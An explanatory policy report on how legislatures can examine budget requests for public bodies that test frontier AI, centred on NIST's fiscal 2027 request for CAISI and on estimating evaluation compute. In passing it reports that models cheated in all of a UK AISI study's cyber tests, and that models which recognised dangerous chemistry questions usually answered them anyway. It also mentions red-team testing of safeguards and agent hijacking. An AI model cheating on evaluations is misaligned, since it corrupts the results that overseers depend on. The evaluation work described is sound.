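# How legislatures can scrutinise requests for frontier AI safety and evaluation resources

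## Public bodies that test frontier AI, and how legislatures fund them

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to find out what these models can do and what harm they might cause. These bodies need specialist staff, secure facilities, tests, access to the models, and computing power (compute), which together make up their evaluation capacity. They may buy compute as hardware, rent it by the hour, or pay for it through a developer's charges for running a model. The legislature relies on a request written by the executive when it votes the money, which is usually a small item in a large department's budget.

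### What a testing body does

Public bodies that test frontier AI mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The US body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed four types of CAISI evaluation: tests of general ability in software, reasoning and mathematics; tests of abilities relevant to national security, in cyber operations, chemistry and biology; quick assessments of new Chinese models; and tests of how well AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) resist attempts to hijack them.

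CAISI gets access to frontier models through memoranda of understanding with their developers, which let its staff use the models before and after release. The developers also waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the models' safeguards. CAISI needs no such agreement to test an open-weight model, because the developer has published the model's numerical parameters for anyone to download. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

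FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a recent test that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts wrote 600 questions about processes that could be used for good or harm, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale kept the questions private so that no model could have learned the answers in training. It then tested roughly 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored about 67%. Scale also found that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway.

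The last step is to interpret the results. A score of 67% is the share of questions answered correctly, and somebody still has to judge how much correct answers would help a novice in a laboratory. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government is responsible for this analysis and any decision that follows from it. Under its memoranda, CAISI shares results with the developer in confidence so that the developer can improve its safeguards. It also passes findings to security agencies through a task force it chairs, and has published some of its reports.

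CAISI's staff also write guidelines for evaluators, help draft standards, and follow the competition between the United States and China in AI, so not all of its funding goes to testing models.

### Four bodies compared

NIST established the American body as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after a directive from President Biden (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). President Trump repealed Biden's order on AI within hours of taking office, but the institute continued. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed more or less the same. In late September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications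 (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). Since October, press reports have called the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Anyone tracing its funding from 2024 to 2027 has to search for all three names; the budget papers for fiscal 2026 and 2027 use CAISI.

No statute defines CAISI's responsibilities. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in mid-2026, points out that its voluntary agreements with developers, testing of foreign models and coordination of other agencies all rest on executive decisions, which a later administration can reverse. CAISI has no permanent director. Its place in the Commerce Department is also in some doubt, because CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October 2026 that three of its senior officials were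 due to move to the White House.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also began in 2023 as a "safety" institute and took its current name in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like CAISI, has no regulatory powers. Transformer nevertheless considers it more influential within the UK government than CAISI is within the US government. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

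The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. The EU's AI Act empowers the Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine developers who break the rules. The other three bodies need the developer's consent to access a closed model. The Commission pays for the office from its own administrative budget and from EU digital programmes, so the cost does not appear as a grant to a separate agency.

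Australia's AI Safety Institute is the newest of these bodies. The government announced it in November 2025 and placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources to advise rather than regulate. Its funding came up at a Senate hearing, which Dudley-Nicholson reported for the Australian Associated Press in *AI on a budget*. The minister said at the time that the institute was still recruiting.

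The table gives the latest figures in these works and NIST's budget papers, as of November 2026 unless a cell has another date. A dash means that none of these sources gives the figure.

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | NIST, Department of Commerce | Executive decision; no statute of its own | No separate count; NIST has 93 positions for all its AI work (fiscal 2026) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026 appropriation) |
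| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Executive decision; no regulatory powers | More than three times CAISI's (mid-2026) | Roughly US$80–90 million a year, from published ratios |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision of 2024; powers under the AI Act | – | – |
| AI Safety Institute (Australia) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Executive decision; advisory | Recruiting (early 2026) | A$3.5 million in its first financial year; A$29.9 million over four years |

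ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. The ratios differ mainly because ABC News uses a CAISI budget of $10 million and Transformer uses about $15 million. The implied British budgets are close, at $80 million and a little under $90 million. Dudley-Nicholson's figure for the UK is A$120 million a year, or about US$80 million if an Australian dollar is worth two-thirds of an American one.

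### Ten, eleven or fifteen million dollars

All three of the figures in circulation for CAISI are defensible. They measure different things.

Congress voted the $10 million for fiscal 2026, which runs from October 2025 to September 2026. Federal Budget IQ, a service that tracks federal spending, quotes the joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators from both chambers set out how they expect agencies to divide the money. The negotiators gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, and within that "up to" $10 million for CAISI. CAISI therefore has a maximum but no guaranteed minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to the appropriators in April to ask for more, omits this distinction and describes the $10 million simply as allocated.

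The $11 million comes from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, in which the administration asks Congress to increase this "existing base" to $27 million. NIST does not explain why the base is $11 million rather than $10 million. Inflation cannot account for the difference, because the adjustment to NIST's overall AI budget is 1.7%, or $170,000 on $10 million. NIST also lists its 2026 AI budget as $56 million, which is $1 million above the floor in the explanatory statement, and this may be the same $1 million. A committee could settle the point with one written question to NIST.

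Transformer estimates that CAISI had $15 million to spend in 2026. The estimate adds half of a $10 million loan to CAISI's appropriation, assuming that CAISI receives the loan over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across government and is housed in the General Services Administration (GSA). The money dates from July 2024, when GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced $10 million for the growth of the institute. It called the money an investment and did not mention repayment. Whether the money is a loan matters because a body has to repay a loan from a later year's budget. The question has come up in Congress, where the House Science Committee recorded a June 2026 amendment on the "reimbursement of loans", which its sponsor withdrew.

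A reader could not confirm the $15 million from NIST's submission. NIST reports a $4.3 million transfer from the General Services Administration for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025. This may well be a first instalment, but NIST does not connect it with CAISI and shows no such transfer for 2026.

The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a separate sum of "up to $15,000,000" for CAISI in fiscal 2027, all of it new appropriation rather than a loan.

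### The American cycle, from request to audit

NIST has three budgets in progress at any time. A timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that in June 2026 the agency was in the middle of fiscal 2026, Congress was considering fiscal 2027, and officials had begun work on fiscal 2028.

NIST begins the budget cycle by drafting a request and sending it to the Commerce Department, which aligns it with the department's priorities. The White House Office of Management and Budget then aligns it with the administration's priorities, and the President sends the result to Congress. Each agency, including NIST, explains its part of the request in a budget justification. NIST's justification does not include what CAISI's own staff first asked for. A 2025 NIST chart marks the stages inside the executive as "pre-decisional", the government's usual label for deliberations it does not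 disclose.

Congress then has two separate powers over the money, each handled by different committees. An authorisation is a law that establishes a programme and may cap its spending, while an appropriation is a law that provides the money. CAISI has had an appropriation without any authorisation of its own. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House Science Committee in June 2026, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million. Transformer attributes that figure to a procedural rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriators. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Representative Jay Obernolte tried to add that figure to the smaller bill, but the committee's record lists the amendment as withdrawn. Even if the amendment had become law, CAISI would still have needed an appropriation to receive the money.

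Authorising committees also examine requests, although they cannot fund them. In a hearing paper prepared in July, the House Science Committee (2026) went through the fiscal 2027 figures for NIST, among others.

The annual appropriations act for Commerce, Justice, Science and related agencies funds NIST, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). Each chamber's appropriations committee writes its own version in a session called a markup, the chambers reconcile the two, and the President signs the result. The House committee approved its fiscal 2027 version on 13 May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, along party lines, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). It reported the bill two days later as the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R.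 8845* (2026). The $15 million for CAISI comes from that committee stage. ABC News was still reporting CAISI's funding as $10 million a year in November.

After an appropriation is signed into law, NIST drafts a plan for dividing the money, which the department and the White House budget office review. According to NIST's chart, Congress then approves the plan before funds arrive. These steps take time, and the cycle often starts late. Negotiators published their agreement for fiscal 2026 in January 2026, three months into the fiscal year. Partly because of such delays, what an agency spends in a given year can differ greatly from what Congress appropriates. In fiscal 2025, NIST had an appropriation of $51 million for all its AI work and made $38 million of obligations, or binding commitments to pay. For fiscal 2026, it expected $70 million of obligations against an appropriation of $56 million,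 which suggests that much of the previous year's money had carried over.

At the end of the funding cycle, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the Commerce Department's inspector general can both audit how NIST used its money. NIST's submission includes an exhibit on how far it has acted on their recommendations. The inspector general's office received $48 million for fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. That is nearly five times CAISI's ceiling, but the office oversees the whole department, including the census, the patent office and the weather service.

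### How the other three cycles differ

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years ahead in a spending review. Each year the government then asks Parliament to approve its formal spending requests, called the Estimates, for the financial year starting in April. Unlike the US Congress, Parliament has no separate authorisation stage before this. UK AISI is a small part of its department's Estimate. Select committees take evidence from ministers and officials. The National Audit Office examines the spending afterwards and reports to the Commons' Public Accounts Committee.

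Australia's financial year starts in July. The government introduces appropriation bills with the budget, and Senate committees question ministers and officials at hearings that are also called estimates. The Australian National Audit Office later audits the spending.

The EU budgets by calendar year, within a financial framework that caps spending for seven years. The Commission drafts the budget, and the Council of member states and the European Parliament can both amend it. The EU normally has to adopt a legal act before it can spend money on a programme, and this act is the nearest equivalent to an American authorisation. The European Court of Auditors reports on the accounts, and Parliament then decides whether to grant the Commission a discharge, which is formal approval of how it carried out the budget.

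Committees' power to change a request varies considerably between these systems. Congress can set its own figures, as it did when the administration requested $27 million for CAISI. The House committee proposed up to $15 million and required the same sum to cover a grant programme on the security and location of AI chips. The administration requested nothing for a manufacturing support programme elsewhere in NIST, and the committee proposed $175 million. Republicans controlled both the committee and the administration, so party loyalty does not by itself stop a legislature from rewriting a budget. The European Parliament has some of the same freedom below its budget ceilings, because the Commission cannot rely on a fixed majority there.

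In the UK and Australia, the government holds office because it has the support of the lower house. A defeat on its budget would threaten its survival, so its own members rarely vote to change a figure. House of Commons rules also allow only ministers to propose new spending, and other members may move to reduce a sum but not to raise it. The Australian constitution likewise reserves spending proposals for the government, and it bars the Senate from amending the main annual bill, even when the government has no majority there. Committees in both countries therefore rely mainly on asking questions.

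Dudley-Nicholson reports that Senator David Pocock, an independent, asked at an estimates hearing why Australia's institute would have so much less money than its British and Canadian peers. The minister, Tim Ayres, replied that it had received "substantial investment" and that its capability "will evolve over time". An estimates hearing cannot change a budget, so Pocock could only get an answer on the record, and Ayres did not say what A$3.5 million would buy or which tests it would not cover. Written funding requests that include these details are especially important when a legislature can only ask questions.

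### Who knows what

Even a committee with full power to rewrite a funding request needs to understand what it covers. The executive knows more about frontier AI than the legislature does, and in the United States that gap widened in 2026. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why.

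There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A test like DualChem loses its value once its questions circulate, and a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it. Developers might also share less if they expected the results to be made public. These are reasons to keep test questions and methods of attack from the public. It is harder to see how they could justify refusing to tell a committee how many models CAISI tested, how long the work took or what it cost.

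Developers in turn know more than either branch of government. They hold the training records, the unreleased versions and the results of their own tests, and in the United States a public tester's access depends on a voluntary agreement. Officials who cannot tell what the next model will be able to do, or when it will arrive, cannot estimate with much confidence the staff and compute they will need to test it.

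The people best placed to advise a legislature on these quantities also have a stake in the answer. ABC News reports that OpenAI, whose models CAISI is meant to test, has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company "could easily go build this over and over again" in any field the government cares about. CAISI's parent agency wrote the request. Each may be right about what the work requires, but a committee that sees only a total cannot tell whether the estimate behind it is careful or optimistic.

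## What a documented link must show: the US request for 2027

A documented link is a written explanation of what work an objective requires, what resources the agency requests for that work, and what result it expects. Without one, a committee can only accept the requested total or pick another. For a body that tests frontier AI, the link has six steps: objective, function, workload, resources, output and outcome.

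### The six steps

The objective is what a government wants to know, prevent or make possible. In an invented example, a government wants early warning when a new open-weight model could help criminals break into power companies' computers. The function is the kind of work that serves this objective, here quick tests of models' ability in cyber operations. The workload is the amount of that work, perhaps three sets of tests on each of ten models a year, all within two weeks of a model's release. The resources are the staff, compute, contracts and equipment the workload needs. The output is what the testing body delivers, such as a warning to the agency that protects power companies. The outcome is what others then do differently; for example, a power company might fix a weakness before anyone attacks it.

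Workload is easy to leave out because a request can read well without it, but it explains the most about a budget's size. In this example, the objective and function would be the same for ten models a year as for a hundred, but the cost would be very different.

A testing body controls its outputs but cannot make anyone act on them, so it would be unfair to judge it by outcomes alone. However, a body that never checks what happened to its reports could go on producing them for years after people stopped reading them.

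| Step | Question for the agency | An answer that would fail, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What do you want to know, prevent or make possible, and for whom? | "To keep the country ahead in AI." No test result could show whether the agency had succeeded. |
| Function | Which kinds of work serve that objective, and how much money goes to each? | "Testing and related activities." The agency could move all the money to the related activities. |
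| Workload | How many models will you test, how thoroughly and how fast? | "Demand is growing rapidly." This would justify any increase at all. |
| Resources | How did you get from that workload to these posts, this compute and these contracts? | "The total reflects our professional judgement." The committee has nothing to check. |
| Output | What will you deliver, to whom and by when? | "Regular reports." Two pages a year would qualify. |
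| Outcome | Who will act on the results, and how will you find out whether they did? | "Greater confidence in AI." Confidence could rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the agency. |

A committee can test a chain by changing one number in it. If the agency in the example expected twenty models instead of ten, its compute bill would roughly double, but the cost of writing the tests would hardly change because staff could reuse them. An agency that derived its request from a workload can quickly explain how such a change would affect it.

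### With the money, without it, and with part of it

The agency should fill in the chain twice for the same year, once with the extra money and once without, so that the legislature can see what the increase would buy. If the legislature sees only the version with the money, it may credit the increase with work that existing staff would have done anyway.

The version without the requested money should describe what the agency could do next year on its existing budget, which may be less than it does now if temporary funding is about to run out.

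Committees also rarely face a choice between full funding and none. The House Appropriations Committee's proposal for CAISI would add about $4 million to the base, a quarter of the increase the administration wanted, before any chip grants. A committee in that position needs a third version of the chain, showing the order in which the agency would add functions as money becomes available. It cannot just scale down the full version, because a quarter of a set of biology tests may be useless.

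### What NIST asked for

NIST requested only one increase for fiscal 2027, and it was for CAISI. The agency's total funding would fall from $1.847 billion to $853.9 million. About two-thirds of that drop comes from one-off projects that Congress had directed NIST to fund. NIST's AI programme would grow by $16.053 million to $73 million, with all of the increase going to CAISI.

The 2027 request is much easier to examine than the 2026 one. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* requested no increases and described AI in a short paragraph, as one of eight priorities within a $618 million laboratory programme. For 2027, NIST gave CAISI's increase its own purposes, list of posts, breakdown of purchases and performance measure. A committee therefore has information on most steps of the chain, although NIST does little to connect them.

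The objectives are the weakest part. NIST wants to accelerate AI innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Testing may increase market share, since foreign customers might prefer systems that a public body has tested for security. But NIST does not make that argument for CAISI, and a committee could not judge a laboratory by sales figures anyway. Further down, NIST gives a more usable aim of identifying the capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats of American and foreign AI systems, but it does not say who needs that information or how soon.

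NIST attributes its objectives to the President's AI Action Plan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all of the plan's tasks that relate to AI readiness. The administration's figure is $27 million. NIST may have found a cheaper way to do the work, IFP's estimate may be too high, or the administration may intend to leave some of the tasks undone. A list of the tasks that the $27 million covers would show which explanation is right.

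At the next step, the function, NIST divides the increase in two. About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of AI systems from the United States and abroad. Another $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The $11 million for rapid testing is separate from the $11 million base. NIST does not say how quickly it would test systems or how many it expects to test. It describes the workload only as "rapidly expanding demands".

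Even the total is slightly uncertain. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), a set of slides from June, shows CAISI's budget rising by $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million. The extra $947,000 is exactly the inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work, so the slides probably include that adjustment in CAISI's increase.

The larger problem is that NIST does not explain what the existing $11 million pays for, how many staff it supports or how many models they test. NIST may not have settled all of this when it prepared the request. According to Gates and Szakal, the executive was still reviewing NIST's plan for spending its 2026 money in late March, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

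The two budget submissions help to date the $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund. In the 2026 submission, NIST recorded a transfer of $5.7 million for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2024. That and the $4.3 million for fiscal 2025 add up to exactly $10 million, so the later transfer looks like the second and last instalment, although NIST does not name CAISI in either entry. IFP and Transformer both put CAISI's current budget at about $15 million. If CAISI was spending that much in 2026, partly out of this money, then going back to $11 million in 2027, as it would without the increase, would be a cut.

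### Thirty-four posts and twenty-five years of work

NIST lists 34 new posts with their grades and salaries. Fourteen are for research scientists, research engineers and evaluation scientists, and eight are for computer scientists, data scientists and IT specialists. Five are for managers and support staff. The other seven are for two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations, two physical scientists, two "members of technical staff" and a standards architect.

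These 34 posts would provide 25 full-time equivalents (FTE) in fiscal 2027, where one FTE is one person working full-time for a year. The figure is lower than 34 because NIST assumes a "lapse" of 25%, the share of the year in which the posts stand empty. That is equivalent to everyone starting on about 1 January 2027. If Congress finished the budget as late as it did for fiscal 2026, NIST would have almost no time to recruit by then, whatever candidates thought of the pay.

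The lapse also makes the first year cheaper than the second. Salaries for the 34 posts would be $4.948 million over a full year, compared with $3.711 million in 2027. With benefits added at the same rate, the difference is about $1.7 million. Congress would have to provide that money in 2028, or CAISI would have to take it from something else, such as compute. NIST's 2027 figures for AI include four more FTE because of posts it funded for only part of 2026, but its entry for the full-year cost of such posts is zero.

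NIST does not say which posts serve which of the two purposes, and the job titles only partly show it. The two cyber specialists clearly match the cybersecurity testing NIST describes. NIST also wants to test for chemical and biological threats, but none of the titles mentions chemistry or biology. The physical scientists could be chemists. A biologist might be among the research scientists, or NIST might plan to hire biologists through contracts or borrow them from another agency. The standards architect does not obviously belong to either purpose.

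Pay and benefits account for $5.083 million of the increase, and everything else accounts for $10.970 million. To the nearest million, these figures match the $5 million for research and published evaluations and the $11 million for rapid testing. This may well be a coincidence. If it is not, NIST has put all the new staff under research and all the purchases under rapid testing, but neither activity could work that way. The committee could find out by asking how many of the 34 people would spend most of their time on rapid tests.

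### Looking for compute in the object classes

Federal law requires the President's budget to classify spending by object class, or what the government buys, such as salaries, contracts or equipment. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines the classes, and its *Object Class Analysis* says they describe the nature of a purchase "regardless of the purpose, function, or program served". The cost of writing a test therefore goes under pay if a CAISI scientist writes it, but under research and development contracts if a research contractor does.

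There is no object class for compute. The $10.970 million left after pay and benefits is spread over eleven lines, and NIST does not mention compute in any of them. A committee can still use the official definitions to work out which lines might include it. OMB's *Object Classification (MAX Schedule O)* (1999) gives an early version, and *Standardized Object Classes Definitions* (Christensen, 2011) gives the Commerce Department's own. The two differ little on the relevant lines, but both are old, and NIST may have newer instructions.

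| Object class | Increase for CAISI | Compute that it could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 23.3 Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $1.918 million | Rented computer systems, and the electricity to run them |
| 25.2 Other services from non-federal sources | $2.132 million | Developers' charges for running a model, if NIST finds no better place for them |
| 25.3 Goods and services from federal sources | $0.579 million | Time on another agency's computers |
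| 25.5 Research and development contracts | $2.963 million | Compute that a contractor uses and includes in its bill |
| 25.7 Operation and maintenance of equipment | $0.336 million | Computer time-sharing and outsourced data centres |
| 31 Equipment | $1.833 million | Hardware that NIST buys |
| Total | $9.761 million | |

Compute could therefore account for anything from nothing to about $9.8 million of the increase. It would reach the upper figure only if all six lines were spent entirely on compute, which is impossible in practice because equipment includes laptops for new staff and research contracts pay for people as well as machines. A university could also spend some of the $829,000 for grants on compute, and counting all of it would raise the upper figure to $10.6 million. Supplies, travel, printing and transport make up the remaining $380,000.

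Two considerations support a lower ceiling. The Department of the Interior, relying on OMB's rules, told its staff in a 2004 handbook not to use class 25.2 for anything related to information technology. If NIST does the same, the ceiling drops to $7.6 million. Excluding research contracts as well, because CAISI would not control a contractor's computers, lowers it to $4.7 million.

Compute rented by the hour from a cloud company is the hardest spending to classify. Both sets of definitions put the rental of computer systems in class 23.3, but they put "computer time-sharing or data center outsourcing" in class 25.7 because the equipment stays in someone else's possession. Cloud computing fits the second description better. On a strict reading, CAISI's increase would include at most $336,000 for it. On a looser reading that allows both classes, the maximum would be $2.254 million, almost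 seven times as much. A committee would learn little from so wide a range about whether CAISI could afford to test the largest models.

In the same table of NIST's submission, the columns for the existing budget cover more than CAISI. The $12.760 million for equipment in the 2027 base, for example, is for a $206.9 million programme that also includes quantum science and biotechnology, and the same base column appears again in the tables for those two fields. Only the column for the increase describes CAISI, so the object classes don't show how much compute it already has.

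The department could fix this without a new law. Its accounting codes have up to eight digits, and OMB requires only the first three. Christensen notes that each bureau can use as much detail as it needs. In 2011 the department had separate codes for translation, email services and the "cultural facilitators" who help census workers. A bureau that wants another code has to submit a number, a definition and a reason. A committee could ask NIST to apply for a code that covers all compute, or to give a total for compute across the existing codes in a footnote.

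### Eight reports instead of four

NIST gives the increase one performance measure, the number of published reports on rapid testing and evaluation of frontier models. It compares results with and without the increase over five years, which is more than many requests offer. The last line of this table divides $16.053 million by the number of extra reports, assuming Congress provides the same sum every year.

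| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reports without it | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra reports | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Cost per extra report | $4.0 million | $2.7 million | $2.3 million | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |

The same arithmetic gives $2.75 million for each report from the existing $11 million base in 2027. This comparison is not a sound basis for judging whether the extra reports are expensive, although their cost per report is above that figure in the first year and close to it by 2029.

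The increase pays for more than reports. If a committee counted only the $5 million for research and published evaluations, each extra report in 2027 would cost $1.25 million. NIST's request doesn't show which sum to divide by the number of extra reports. The measure also leaves out some of CAISI's work, including the results it shares with developers in confidence.

Reports also differ too much for a count to mean much. The measure treats all four types of evaluation in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) alike. A test on the scale of DualChem would count as one report, as would a quick assessment of a single Chinese model. If CAISI's managers needed to reach eight reports, they would have good reason to choose quick assessments or to publish one study in two parts.

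A body's capacity is what it could do if it had to. CAISI might spend a year building tests for biological risks and be much better prepared as a result, but publish very little. It might also publish twelve reports on easy subjects and have nobody who could test a dangerous new model at short notice. An order to stop publishing, like the one reported in June and discussed in a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), can also make the number of publications fall sharply while capacity stays the same.

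In the forecast, the number of reports with the funding increase rises by half between 2027 and 2029, although the sum requested is for one year and NIST proposes no further growth. Some of the rise could come from having all 34 people for a full year instead of 25 FTE, but that is only 36% more staff time, while the number of extra reports rises by 75%. The total then stays at twelve after 2029, which is hard to explain if demand for CAISI's work is growing as fast as NIST believes.

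### The request as a full chain

The next table sets out the request in the six steps, with two more rows for the comparisons. The middle column comes from NIST's submission or from arithmetic on it. Every entry in the right-hand column is an invented example of what NIST could add, not a NIST plan or an estimate of what CAISI needs.

| Step | In NIST's request | Illustration (invented) |
|---|---|---|
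| Objective | Faster innovation, adoption of American AI and market dominance; identify capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats | Tell security agencies, within ten working days of getting access to a model, whether it gives attackers significant new help |
| Function | Rapid testing, $11 million; research and published evaluations, $5 million | Rapid testing, 16 FTE; research and published evaluations, 9 FTE |
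| Workload | "Rapidly expanding demands" | 20 models in 2027: 16 quick tests and 4 in-depth studies |
| Resources: staff | 34 posts, 25 FTE, $5.083 million | Quick tests, 4 FTE (six people for two weeks each); building and updating tests, 12 FTE; in-depth studies, 4 FTE (six people for two months each); research on methods, 5 FTE |
| Resources: compute | No figure; the object classes allow up to $9.8 million | $3 million, with the prices and quantities behind it |
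| Resources: other | The rest of the $10.970 million, by object class only | $5.1 million for outside experts and contracts to build tests; $2.87 million for secure equipment, grants and smaller items |
| Output | 8 published reports in 2027 | Results for 20 models: 8 in published reports and 12 for developers and security agencies only |
| Outcome | No measure | Share of serious safeguard failures that developers fix before release; decisions in which agencies used a result |
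| Without the increase | 4 published reports in 2027 | 8 models: 7 quick tests and 1 in-depth study, with no new tests in chemistry or biology |
| With $4 million of it | Not given | Cyber testing first: 5 more quick tests, with chemistry and biology left as they are |

The invented sums add up to the real $16.053 million and would fit within NIST's object classes. Even a wrong entry can be useful, because the committee's advisers could challenge it. If they thought an in-depth study needed twelve people instead of six, NIST would have to defend its figure or change it. The advisers would also see that the change would require another 4 FTE, or about $800,000 at the average cost of the new staff.

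### What the detail costs

Agencies can reasonably object that preparing budget tables takes evaluators away from testing. The evaluators are the people who know how long a test takes and how much compute it uses, and CAISI has few of them. Requirements also tend to accumulate, because committees add new ones more readily than they drop old ones. Congress recognised this problem in the Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024, which requires agencies to list outdated or duplicative reporting requirements in their annual budget justifications. OMB (2025) added that duty to its instructions.

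A one-page table, though, should cost little. If two evaluators and a budget analyst each spent two weeks on it, their six weeks of work would cost about $23,000 at the average cost of the new staff, or less than 0.2% of the increase. Later years would take less time because they would only be updating the figures. A committee could also use the agency's list of outdated reports to find an old requirement to drop in exchange.

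Much of the work may already be done. NIST expects the increase to add $5,000 to its spending on transporting goods and $14,000 to its spending on printing. If NIST based those figures on actual plans, somebody has presumably estimated the compute too, and the committee is only asking to see that estimate. If NIST instead applied standard percentages to a total, there may be no estimate to show, which the committee would want to know before it voted.

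A more serious risk is that an agency required to give an exact number will give one it can't support. Nobody can say in April 2026 exactly how many important models will appear in 2027. The table works just as well with a range and a sentence on what would push the workload to either end.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. A detailed workload can reveal which dangers a government tests for and, by omission, which it does not. Model names can expose a developer's release plans, and a contractor's name alone may suggest the method. The agency can give these details to the committee in a closed annex and publish only money, FTE and numbers of models for each broad function. Even a broad category can reveal a gap if its entry is zero, which is a good reason to combine chemistry and biology in public, as NIST already does. The case for hiding the total for compute is much weaker. A sum of $3 million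 would not reveal which models CAISI tests or how, and NIST has already said publicly that it wants to hire two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations.

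## Estimating the compute that evaluations need

NIST's request for CAISI contains no figure for compute. An agency can calculate one from its workload, mostly by multiplication. A flat percentage, such as the 8% that the Institute for Progress allows for compute in its estimate of CAISI's needs, is quicker but doesn't show how the cost would change if CAISI tested each model more thoroughly.

### The formula

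Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. An agency can estimate a year's compute cost as:

(models × tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token) + hosting open-weight models + safeguard testing + research experiments + failed runs

The part in brackets covers planned tests of closed models, which the agency reaches through the developer's service. "Models" is the number it tests in a year, counting a model twice if the developer updates it and the agency repeats the tests. "Tasks" is the number of separate problems each model gets. A model that fails a task once may succeed the next time, so testers usually allow several attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, gave each model five attempts at each of 71 short hacking exercises.

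"Tokens per attempt" includes everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. An AI agent usually rereads its earlier steps before each new one, so a long attempt can use tens of millions of tokens even though the agent writes far fewer.

The price per token is an average, because developers charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and they discount text their service has just read. Prices also vary widely between models. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, compared with $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

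The other four terms work differently:

- Hosting. An agency can run an open-weight model itself. It then pays for processors (GPUs) by the hour instead of for tokens, so it should leave these models out of the brackets to avoid counting them twice.
- Safeguard testing. Testers try to make a model do what its developer has blocked. They often continue until they succeed or give up, so the agency has to set a limit per model.
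- Research experiments. These improve the tests themselves, and they can use more compute than testing does. Outside the cyber tests, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models ten attempts at each of 398 tasks, which makes 23,880 runs. By comparison, UK AISI made 475 runs per model when it tested five models for a July 2026 study, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026).
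- Failed runs. AISI warns that bugs can stop an agent from solving a task it could otherwise manage. On two of the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) that Hugging Face discusses, faults in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs. Testers may also have to repeat a run in which the model cheated, and UK AISI's July study found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability.

### A worked example

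The table applies the formula to an invented testing body. The middle case uses five attempts and a limit of 50 million tokens, which are UK AISI's settings for its hacking exercises. The high case uses UK AISI's 100-million-token limit for a longer simulated attack, and eight attempts, as in Hugging Face's example of a reliable test. The price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, is an assumption taken from Hugging Face. All other figures are assumptions for this example.

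| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 10 | 16 | 24 |
| Tasks per model | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Tokens per attempt | 10 million | 50 million | 100 million |
| Average price per million tokens | $0.50 | $1 | $2 |
| Cost of testing closed models | $15,000 | $800,000 | $11,520,000 |
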